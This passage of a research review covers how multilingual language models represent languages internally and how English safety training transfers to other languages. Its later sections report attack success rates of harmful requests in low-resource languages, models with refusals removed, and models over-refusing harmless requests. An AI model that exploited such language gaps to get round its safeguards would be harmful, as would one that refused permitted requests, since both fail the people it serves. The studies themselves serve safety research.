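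The comparison also changes more than the script of one language. The researchers romanised all the non-Latin languages before rerunning the method, and the neurons it selects for one language depend on the other languages in the comparison. A neuron active on Hindi in either script may drop off the list if it also becomes active on Urdu once both are in Latin letters.

English is already in Latin letters, so romanisation leaves it unchanged. Yet some English neurons appear only on the list from the original-script run. They must have dropped out because the text in the other languages changed.

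The same problem weakens the comparison with English. A neuron that responds to Latin letters in general would be active on every romanised language, so its entropy would be high and the method would discard it. The near-zero overlap shows that romanised Hindi and English share almost no language-specific neurons, but they may share many that the method discards.

Verma and colleagues also replaced the neurons' activations on English text in Llama-3.2-1B with averages from Hindi text, and vice versa. Replacing the English neurons found only in the original-script run raised perplexity by 50%, while replacing those found in both runs changed it by only 5% in either language. The Hindi neurons found only in the original-script run had large but inconsistent effects. Changing them multiplied perplexity by 7.7 in Llama-3-8B but cut it by about two thirds in Llama-3.2-1B, a drop the researchers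 attribute to the model switching into fluent English.

The researchers conclude that text generation depends most on neurons that are still identified as language-specific when the surface of the text changes. Their shuffling experiment supports this. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that were still identified after shuffling multiplied perplexity by 2.8, while zeroing the others raised it by 8%. But the romanisation experiment suggests the opposite, because the neurons identified only in the original script had the larger effects.

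### Script, spelling or language

French, Spanish, Indonesian and Vietnamese all use Latin letters, but each has neurons whose loss harms mainly that language. If these neurons responded only to script, the four languages would have the same ones.

Verma and colleagues' own data also count against script as the full explanation. Their two romanised versions both use Latin letters and differ only in diacritics, yet their lists overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the list for the original script. Removing diacritics can change how the tokenizer splits a word, so a spelling change within one script may matter almost as much as a change of script.

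"Written form", in the sense of which tokens appear and how often, is therefore a better description than "script" or "language identity". The distinction hardly matters for ordinary text, because most languages have one usual spelling and the neurons still distinguish them. But someone who found "Hindi neurons" using Devanagari text, and then monitored or edited those neurons, could miss Hindi typed in Latin letters.

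Some parts of a model do respond to more abstract properties of a language than its script. When Verma and colleagues tested how well activations predict a language's family, grammar and sounds, the neurons on both the original-script and romanised lists predicted them best. This small shared group may be closer to what "language identity" suggests, although neurons can predict a property without the model using it.

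Serbian allows a cleaner comparison, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic and can convert between them almost letter by letter. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) gave five Gemma 3 models 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts, with no tokens shared between the two versions, and compared the sparse-autoencoder features active at the last token.

| Sentences compared | Average overlap of active features |
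|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. The overlap for the same sentence rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

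The two studies count different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Verma and colleagues'. Karne counted every active feature, including those for what the sentence is about, while Verma and colleagues counted only units that distinguish one language from others. A model can represent a Serbian sentence's meaning the same way in both scripts and still have separate features for reading each script. Karne also looked only at the last token, which leaves out features that are active on individual words earlier in the sentence. Serbian is an unusually favourable case because both scripts are in wide everyday use, whereas a model has probably seen little Chinese in Latin letters.

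### Changing the tokens and training again

Comparing existing languages can't isolate the effect of tokens, because languages also differ in grammar, subject matter and amount of text. Researchers can instead change which tokens two languages share and train a new model for each version.

Kallini and colleagues did this for English paired with six languages. In one version, the languages shared tokens as usual. In another, every token received a new number when it appeared in the second language, so the model treated it as unrelated to the English one. The text and its division into tokens stayed the same. They then trained each model, in English only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows each model's accuracy in the second language; guessing would give 33%.

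| Second language | Usual shared tokens | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 33.8% |

Accuracy in English stayed between 75% and 79%, so the models had learned the task. Very little of that learning transferred to the other language without shared tokens. Sharing tokens with similar meanings in both languages helped most. In Arabic, sharing only those tokens gave 61.1% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for an equal number of tokens with dissimilar meanings.

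In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) had already used such cloned languages.

Gaber and colleagues added invented facts to the training text, such as the products of an imaginary company, and varied how often each fact appeared in each language. They then fitted an equation to the model's accuracy on questions in language A:

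accuracy in A = α + β(A) × appearances in A + β(B) × appearances in B

The ratio β(B)/β(A) measures how much reading a fact in language B helps, relative to reading it in language A. At 100%, both help equally, and at 0%, reading it in language B doesn't help at all. Scores slightly below zero reflect noise. The researchers averaged the two directions.

| Languages in training | Score |
|---|---|
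| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| Two copies of English, separate tokens | −2.6% |
| Two copies, 20% of each embedding shared | 8.6% |
| Two copies, 50% of each embedding shared | 82.7% |
| English and Arabic in Latin letters | −0.3% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words replaced by English equivalents | 12.6% |
| The same replacement with a shuffled dictionary | 3.0% |

The model learned nothing about a fact in one copy of English from reading it in the other. A model with seven billion weights did no better, scoring −1.5%. The embeddings of the two copies had a similar overall structure, but matching tokens did not end up with matching embeddings, so the model had in effect learned English twice. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings, the score reached 78.6%, but training still moved those embeddings apart.

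This is the strongest evidence for the token argument, because the copies have the same script, grammar and subject matter, and separate tokens were still enough to keep knowledge separate. It is also evidence against script as the cause, because shared tokens raised the score only when they had the same meaning. Writing Arabic in Latin letters did not raise it, but replacing Arabic words with English words of the same meaning did, even though the word order and grammar remained Arabic.

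Tokens can't be the whole cause, though. With nearly all its words replaced, Arabic still scored only 12.6%, and Russian reached 23.3%. Gaber and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to flaws in the dictionary and to linguistic differences that replacing words doesn't remove.

Both studies also measured transfer between languages, not which neurons the model uses. A model could use separate neurons for each copy of English, or store separate facts in the same neurons. Running the entropy method on a model trained on two copies of English would test the argument more directly.

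*Understanding Cross-Lingual Syntactic Transfer in Multilingual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports that removing shared vocabulary did not necessarily make French and Italian word embeddings less alike when a model learned both languages together. A model can therefore represent two languages with similar internal structure without shared tokens, even where it does not transfer facts between them.

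### Do separate experts help?

*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that separate components are useful for at least some tokens, rather than a useless by-product of different tokens.

The researchers wanted a small model that needed little compute to compare ways of training routers, so they needed text with an obvious correct division among experts. They considered artificial grammars, text genres and the classes in text-classification datasets before choosing languages. To make the division as clean as possible, they picked eight languages with different scripts: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. All the text came from Wikipedia. The model had a single layer with 32 experts, and four ran on each token, so every language could have four experts of its own.

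Even these languages do not separate perfectly. A classifier trained to identify a token's language was right 79% of the time. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages, and Japanese also uses Chinese characters.

Falke and colleagues then forced some tokens to use only the experts reserved for their language and let the router assign the rest freely. Forcing every token gave the worst predictions, but forcing only about half, those the classifier identified most confidently, gave better predictions than any fully learned router. Reserved experts therefore help with tokens typical of one language but worsen predictions when generic tokens must use them too.

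But different scripts did not guarantee specialised experts. As with OpenMoE and Qwen3, the result depended on how much text the load-balancing penalty averaged over. If the penalty was applied to one sequence at a time, experts could specialise only when it was weak, which left other experts underused. Applying it across many sequences let experts specialise while keeping them all in use.

Fan and colleagues found no advantage in giving each language its own expert, but their four languages all used Latin script, and they assigned every token in a language to its expert, including generic tokens. Either difference could explain why their result was less favourable. Repeating the half-and-half test with eight Latin-script languages would show whether reserved experts help because the languages differ or because the scripts differ.

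## What languages share inside the model

A model can have neurons that are necessary only for Spanish and still process a Spanish sentence much like its English translation. Some combinations of the numbers in a hidden state can encode which language a sentence is in, while others encode its meaning.

### A language average plus a meaning

The simplest account treats a hidden state as a sum:

hidden state ≈ language average + meaning

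The first term is the same for every sentence in a language, and the second is roughly the same for a sentence and its translation. Averaging the hidden states of many sentences in a language estimates the first term, and subtracting that average from a sentence's hidden state estimates the second. The table does this for invented hidden states of two numbers each. The average is (5, 3) for English and (2, 5.5) for Spanish.

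| Sentence | Hidden state | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep | (7, 2) | (2, −1) |
| The bank is closed | (3, 4) | (−2, 1) |
| El perro está dormido (the dog is asleep) | (4, 5) | (2, −0.5) |
| El banco está cerrado (the bank is closed) | (0, 6) | (−2, 0.5) |

Before the subtraction, "The bank is closed" is 1.4 units from the Spanish sentence about the dog and 3.6 units from its own translation, so a search for the nearest Spanish sentence would return the wrong one. After the subtraction, the distances are 4.3 and 0.5, and the search would return the translation.

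Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, ran this search on 3,000 sentences in six languages, using mBERT and XLM-R, two older models trained to fill in missing words. Subtracting the averages raised accuracy from 77.6% to 83.8% in mBERT and from 88.3% to 92.3% in XLM-R. Fitting a linear map between languages on a few thousand translated sentences raised it to 98% or more. The languages must therefore differ by more than a fixed shift, but a fairly simple transformation can mostly undo the difference.

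The average also holds only part of the information about the language. A classifier could identify the language of an mBERT hidden state, out of 73 languages, with 96% accuracy before the subtraction and 85% after. By contrast, Libovický and colleagues found that subtracting the averages from static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, cut accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, no better than guessing.

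### From averages to subspaces

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) examined how hidden states vary around these averages for 88 languages in XLM-R. For each language, they found the directions along which its hidden states varied most, which together form a subspace. A typical language's subspace had 335 of the 768 dimensions, and discarding the rest made the model's predictions only slightly worse.

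They then restricted each language's hidden states to the directions along which another language's hidden states vary. Predictions became much worse when the hidden states were also centred on the other language's average, but only moderately worse in the middle layers when they kept their own language's average. In those layers, the hidden states of different languages vary along much the same directions but around different averages.

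Moving a hidden state from one language's centre to another's also changes the output language. Chang and colleagues did this in one layer at a time, adding the difference between the two languages' averages and restricting the result to the target language's directions. The share of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the share in the original language's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. Other directions encoded a token's position or part of speech in much the same way in every language.

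The averages differ along only a few directions, at most ten for eleven languages. In *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed these directions from every hidden state. Unlike subtracting an average, this also removes any variation between sentences along those directions. They matched sentences in 36 languages with their English translations.

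| Model | Unchanged | Averages subtracted | Language directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 37.5% | 39.6% | 44.6% |
| XLM-R | 57.7% | 61.1% | 65.1% |

The removed directions also reflected how similar the languages were in grammar, so the "language" part of a hidden state probably includes sentence structure.

### What removal leaves behind

Better matching of translations doesn't show that the language has gone, or that a model works better without it. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested both ideas on four recent models with seven to nine billion weights, using mathematics problems in eleven languages. They first measured how a problem's hidden state changed with translation, and how much of that change lay within ten language directions:

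share captured = (length of the change inside the subspace)² / (length of the whole change)²

The language directions captured the smallest share of the change in layers a little past the middle. On school mathematics problems, that share was between 24% and 46%, depending on the model and on how the researchers built the subspace. In two models, the ten directions of greatest overall variation, chosen without language labels, captured slightly more of the change than the ten built from language averages.

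In three of the four models, removing the directions built from language averages reduced an existing language classifier's accuracy from 100% to between 24% and 36%. But a new classifier, trained on the altered hidden states, identified the language correctly more than 99% of the time in every model. The first classifier had relied on the removed directions, and the same information was available elsewhere in the hidden states.

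In the behavioural test, Punglia and colleagues evaluated an earlier proposal to weaken the language directions in the middle layers, where they might interfere with reasoning, and strengthen them near the output. They tried 37 versions on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the most accurate version and the one that most often answered correctly in the language of the question.

| Directions changed | Correct | In the right language | Both |
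|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten, at half the usual strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One, at the usual strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The most accurate version often switched languages, so it gave fewer answers that a user might want. A limit on answer length may explain part of its gain in accuracy. The unmodified model reached the 512-token limit on 79% of its Telugu answers, and English usually needs fewer tokens for the same content. Changing one direction improved the combined score by 1.6 points, but the researchers chose this version using the same problems they scored it on.

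They produced a similar trade-off by changing the prompt instead of the hidden states. When they left the problem in its original language but gave the worked examples and answer cue in English, GLM-Z1's accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but the share of answers in the original language fell by 77 points. Adding an instruction to answer in the original language reversed that fall and kept much of the accuracy gain. The model then scored 74.6%, compared with 70.8% when the whole prompt was in the original language. A model can apparently benefit from an English context while answering in another language.

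### Into the shared space and out again

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, propose a three-stage version of Tang and colleagues' account. In this version, the model converts the text into a shared form, solves the task in its middle layers, and then turns the result back into the language of the request. The proposal began with an observation about Vicuna and Mistral, two models trained mostly on English. When the researchers converted the hidden states at each layer into the nearest tokens, non-English requests gave mostly English tokens in the middle layers and mostly non-English tokens before and after.

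The paper tests the stages by disabling language-specific neurons in one group of layers at a time. It uses "neuron" to mean any row or column of a weight matrix, including the attention matrices. The table shows the change in Mistral's score on a reading test, in percentage points.

| Layers affected | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Middle | −3.9 | −8.7 |
| Late | −0.7 | −1.0 |

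The first row supports the idea that the early layers convert other languages into something the rest of the model can use. This also fits the finding that Qwen3 misread Bengali mathematics problems without its early Bengali experts. The middle row is harder to interpret. In Vicuna, the same change lowered scores in English and the other languages by at least 15 points each. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model solves tasks in English, but the selected neurons may not have been specific to any language.

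*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues, which found that LLaMA-2's middle layers give more probability to English words than to words in the language of the prompt. The model may be translating the prompt into English, or it may be using abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The method can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because it converts every hidden state into words of some language. The bias toward English also depends on the training text. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese replaced English as the main internal language in a version of Llama built for Chinese and English.

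Moving concepts between languages gives more direct evidence of a shared space. In one example from *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026), a model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace its hidden states at that word with the average of its hidden states from translating "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. If the model then writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the average must have carried the concept without fixing the output language. They tested 256 pairs of concepts this way in EuroLLM, a model trained mainly on European languages. For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word normally.

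Some of the apparent improvement came from avoiding particular mistakes. A model translating the French word "coin" ("corner") into English may copy it unchanged. Inserting the concept from other languages can prevent this without making the model a better translator in general.

### Neurons that move activations between spaces

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* proposes that particular feed-forward neurons move hidden states into and out of the shared space. To find them, the paper first averages the hidden states of English sentences and their translations to get a centre for the shared space in each layer. It then adds one neuron's output at a time and measures whether the hidden state moves closer to that centre. Neurons in the first 20 layers that move it closer count as inbound. Outbound neurons, in the last 12 layers, are those that move it closer to the average for a single language.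 This procedure assumes that the shared space lies near English, so it can't provide independent evidence that the space leans towards English.

Disabling 1,000 inbound neurons in Llama-3-8B (0.2% of its neurons) greatly reduced the model's tendency to represent a sentence and its translation more similarly than two unrelated sentences. Disabling 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The researchers also tested questions where the model's original answer had scored above 0.5 for word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1.

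| Language | Original score | Change without inbound neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

Surprisingly, Italian and Dutch suffered most, even though they start closest to English and should need the least help to reach an English-like space. Japanese and Korean never fully converged with the other languages, even in the middle layers, so the model may rely less on the shared space when it answers in them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) likewise describes the shared structure found by earlier researchers as partial.

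Inbound neurons are mostly not language-specific. The lists of inbound neurons for Italian and Dutch overlap by 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even those for Japanese and Dutch overlap by 0.39. The activity of outbound neurons depends more on the language, and their lists overlap less, at 0.51 and 0.23 for the same pairs. This suggests that many of the language-specific neurons that other studies found near the output turn a shared representation into a particular language.

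### How sharing develops during training

During training, models seem to separate languages first and merge them later. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) followed a small 24-layer BLOOM model through training. After 1,000 steps, a classifier could accurately identify the language of a hidden state at every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also dropped in the middle layers, but remained high near the output.

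The neurons for individual concepts also changed during training. For each of 200 concepts, the researchers ranked neurons in each language by how well their activity predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. By the end, about a sixth of the top 500 neurons were the same for any two languages, with the most overlap in the middle layers.

Activating the neurons found for "earthquake" in Spanish text made the model write about earthquakes without a prompt. It wrote in Spanish after 10,000 training steps, but in English after 400,000. Neurons found in Swahili text did not lead the model to write in Swahili for any concept at any stage of training. The model seems to express shared concepts most easily in the languages that dominate its training text.

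Riemenschneider and Frank argue that a model with limited capacity saves space by storing a concept once instead of once per language. However, they found the same trends in a BLOOM model more than ten times larger, where space is less limited. Limited capacity may therefore be only part of the reason that languages share concepts inside a model.

Two other studies describe a similar progression. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds that multilingual models gradually combine their features into ones that work across languages. In *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights first learns to translate by copying words, which works when two languages use the same word. It later develops a mechanism for translating words that look different.

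Körner and colleagues report that shared concepts appear early in training, which seems to conflict with this picture. But they studied EuroLLM, which was trained on four trillion tokens, and examined 26 checkpoints, about 150 billion tokens apart if evenly spaced. An early checkpoint may already have been trained on as much text as some smaller models are in total.

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. All four developed similar middle layers, where close to 60% of neurons responded about equally to both languages. The model trained without sentence pairs had slightly more language-specific neurons. By one cut-off, it had 4,666 for Finnish, compared with about 4,500 in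 the others. The training data for all four models included some text from the translation collections, so the experiment tests the effect of placing sentences next to their translations. This pairing is apparently unnecessary for a model to develop neurons that respond to both languages.

### When a skill reaches another language

Ravisankar and colleagues asked whether closeness to English can explain why a model answers the same question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. For each multiple-choice question, they checked whether the hidden state for each answer option was closer to that of its own English translation than to that of a different option's translation. They compared questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in both languages with questions it answered correctly only in English.

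In 30 of 33 comparisons across languages and tests, using this measure and two variants, the questions answered correctly in both languages were closer to English in the layer where the languages matched best, usually a middle layer. Only eight of these differences were statistically significant, so closeness to English is a consistent predictor but often a weak one.

An intervention gives stronger evidence. The researchers took 148 questions that the model answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian, and copied part of the English hidden state into the Italian run. At layer 14 of 32, this corrected 68.9% of the answers. Some of those corrections could have come from copying the answer letter, so the researchers also tried hidden states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. For 41.2% of the questions, only the hidden state from the matching English question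 corrected the answer. The model could answer these questions, but the Italian text had not produced the necessary middle-layer state.

If language-specific neurons help text reach that state, strengthening them might improve a model's performance in its weaker languages. Mondal and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. They trained the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in other languages. The table shows Llama's accuracy.

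| Treatment of the language's neurons | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Held at their average for the language | 79.5% | 75.2% | 70.4% |
| Trained on the English task | 80.1% | 74.9% | 69.8% |

Training random neurons gave similar results. On a question-answering test, holding the Chinese neurons at their average values cut Llama's share of exact answers from 56% to 10%. Mondal and colleagues suspect that these neurons are also needed for the task itself, so fixing their values would disrupt it.

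The experiment gives weaker evidence about training neurons than about setting them to fixed values. In each training run, the researchers also trained the attention layers, and that alone may have been enough to learn the task. They trained the Urdu neurons on English examples, which seldom activate such neurons and so would barely change some of their weights.

Zhao and colleagues report the opposite result, but they trained language-specific neurons on text in the language itself. Training these neurons on 400 Wikipedia documents per language raised average scores on four tests by 1.7 to 2.9 points in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili, while training random neurons brought no gain. But English scores also rose by 3.5 points without any English documents, so the benefit can't have come only from better knowledge of each language.

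A behaviour trained in English can carry over to another language only if inputs in that language reach the components that the training changed. This happens more often for languages that converge with English in the middle layers, though it may happen for one question and not the next. Even then, the behaviour may not carry over, because similar hidden states for two sentences don't guarantee that the model will do the same thing with both. Leino and Tiedemann's models represented English and Finnish sentences similarly, but in Gaber and colleagues' experiments, reading a fact in English gave a model almost no help in recalling it in Arabic.

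## What safety training in English does in other languages

To find out whether safety training crosses languages, researchers can train a model in one language and compare its behaviour in others before and after. Many of these experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers collect prompts with two answers each, one better than the other, and adjust the weights to lower this loss:

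loss = −ln σ(β × [gain for the better answer − gain for the worse answer])

Each gain is the rise in an answer's log probability since training began. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can drift from its starting point.

### Less toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. They tested the models in 17 languages on prompts designed to provoke toxic text, sampling 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

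| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of those models' weights to save computation. All six models produced somewhat less fluent text after the training.

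To explain the result, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic English comments, then searched mGPT for neurons whose output weights resembled the direction the classifier had learned. Of the 100 closest matches, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of these raised the probability of related words in several languages. One promoted words for "woman" or "female" in English, Russian, Dutch and French, among others. The 36 neurons were active on toxic prompts in many languages before the English training, and their activity fell in all of those languages afterwards.

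Lowering these 36 activations by hand, without any training, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The neurons therefore influence toxicity in many languages. Restoring their original activity in the trained model would show how much of the training's effect depends on them.

### Helpfulness and reward models

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) studied general helpfulness rather than safety. They started from Aya 23 8B, which had learned to follow instructions in 23 languages but had no preference training. They gave it preference training on 50,000 prompts, either all in English or divided equally among five languages. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the trained and original models' answers in languages absent from the preference data.

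| Preference data | Method | Trained model better | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% |

In RLOO, the model writes new answers during training and a second model, the reward model, scores them. English data helped a little in other languages, but the same number of prompts spread over five languages helped much more. Even in English, the model trained with RLOO won more comparisons after training on five languages (55.5%) than after training on English alone (47.5%).

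Developers can also train the reward model in one language and use it in another. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained small reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs or on machine translations of them. They tested how often each model scored the better of two answers higher. The table covers the safety part of the test.

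| Test language | Llama, trained in test language | Llama, trained in English | Qwen, trained in test language | Qwen, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Italian | 88.5% | 88.7% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Korean | 80.9% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| Chinese | 81.2% | 82.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |

The English-trained models performed better in every comparison. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the models' hidden states. English training changed these least, while Korean training made the hidden states for different languages more alike. But translation errors could also have worsened the performance of the models trained in other languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) had found similar transfer in summarisation and dialogue, where a reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language.

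Developers can avoid the cost of collecting Korean judgements if a reward model trained on English judgements also works in Korean. They still use Korean prompts to train the model that it scores, so its success doesn't show that English-only training is sufficient.

### Teaching refusal in English

Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour from writing less toxic text, and the earlier studies that Li and colleagues review found that refusals transferred little from English to other languages. The 2026 experiments are more encouraging, but their results depend on the model.

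*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction had been removed, so they answered most harmful requests. The researchers trained them with DPO on 2,889 examples in English or on that many in each of 12 European languages. They then tested the models on 1,400 harmful requests per language. The table gives attack success rates, and its "six languages" columns give averages for Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

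| Training data | 8B, English | 8B, six languages | 70B, English | 70B, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 59.0% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| English only | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.9% |

English training alone removed most of the failures in both models. The paper concludes that it is still not enough, which fits the 70B model, where English-only training left an attack success rate of 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. But the 8B model did worse with all 12 languages than with English alone, which fits neither that conclusion nor the paper's statement that the 12-language data was best for both sizes. The 12-language runs also used 12 times as many examples, so the effect of more languages can't be separated from the effect of more data.

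The 8B model's low rates may partly reflect a change of language. After English-only training, the share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model kept answering in the user's language almost every time. A small model that has learned to refuse in English may respond to a Slovenian request by refusing in English.

Both models had refused harmful requests before someone altered them, so the training may have restored an old behaviour more than it taught a new one. That can't fully explain the 8B model's results, because the released version, with its refusals intact, had attack success rates of 34% in Slovenian and 35% in Latvian, compared with 2% and 6% for the English-trained version. However, every training example rewarded a refusal, so a general tendency to refuse would also have lowered these rates. Scores on a general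 knowledge exam barely changed, which suggests the models still answered ordinary questions.

The researchers also trained the 8B model in one language at a time. After English training, the attack success rate averaged 2.7% in the other 11 languages. After Latvian training, the average was 22.0%, and the rate in English was 35%. The model may have learned less from Latvian examples because it understands Latvian less well, or the synthetic Latvian examples may have been lower quality.

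*How I Aligned Your Model* tested transfer from many languages at once. The researchers trained three models on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages, first to imitate example answers and then with DPO. They measured attack success rates in the 43 non-English training languages and in 16 languages not in the training set.

| Model | Trained languages | Unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
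| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Apertus and Llama improved nearly as much in the unseen languages as in the trained ones. Developers may therefore not need safety data in every language they support, though this experiment can't show how few languages would be enough.

### Which languages gain least

Li and colleagues found the smallest relative drop in toxicity in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data. Toxicity fell more in languages where the model's hidden states better matched toxic sentences with their English translations, with a correlation of 0.73. The four languages also differ from English in other ways, so the correlation can't separate the effect of scarce text from that of grammar or script.

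The average for Apertus hides weak results in Zulu and Hausa. Its attack success rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, while the other 14 unseen languages all ended at 2.1% or lower. A lack of related languages in the training set doesn't explain this. Zulu is related to Swahili, which was in the set, whereas Georgian and Basque have no relatives there and their rates still fell to 1.3% and 1.7%.

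Including a language in the training set doesn't guarantee that the model will become safer in that language. Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training that included Amharic.

The attack success rate depends as much on the model and the test as on the language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), whose main method trains selected neurons, includes a version trained only on high-resource languages. Its attack success rate on a translated set of harmful requests was 1.2% for Gemma 2 9B and 5.9% for Qwen3 8B. On MultiJail, another multilingual set, the rate for Qwen3 was 23.4%.

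### How many target-language examples?

A few examples in the target language can narrow the gap without changing the weights. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

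The researchers built a small classifier from the models' activations in high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. While the model wrote its answer, they strengthened its tendency to refuse if the classifier had labelled the request harmful and weakened it otherwise. They judged the method by its selectivity:

selectivity = harmful requests refused (%) − harmless requests refused (%)

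In the low-resource languages, selectivity rose from about 34 points to 54.5. It would be about 78 if the models refused harmful requests as often as they do in high-resource languages and refused harmless ones no more than before, so the method closed a little under half of the gap. Llama benefited from the target-language examples, while for Qwen and Gemma, an adjustment using only high-resource languages was enough to improve selectivity.

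Safety training may not need example answers in the target language. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to match its own safe behaviour in a language such as English when it responds in a language such as Javanese. The method requires multilingual requests but no written responses, which are the expensive part of a safety dataset.

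Adding more data is less dependable. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports that training on a mixture of multilingual and safety examples didn't consistently close the safety gap in low-resource languages. Training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on ordinary instructions in a single language, meant only to improve their command of that language, made them give more unsafe answers. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests in one language can also weaken its refusals in others.

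### Refusing harmless requests

A model can become safer by refusing more requests of every kind. *How I Aligned Your Model* checks for this with harmless versions of its harmful requests, which replace the dangerous parts and keep the rest of the wording. The table shows how often the models refused the harmless versions.

| Model | English, before → after | Other languages, before | After imitation | After DPO |
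|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 20.8% → 6.2% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

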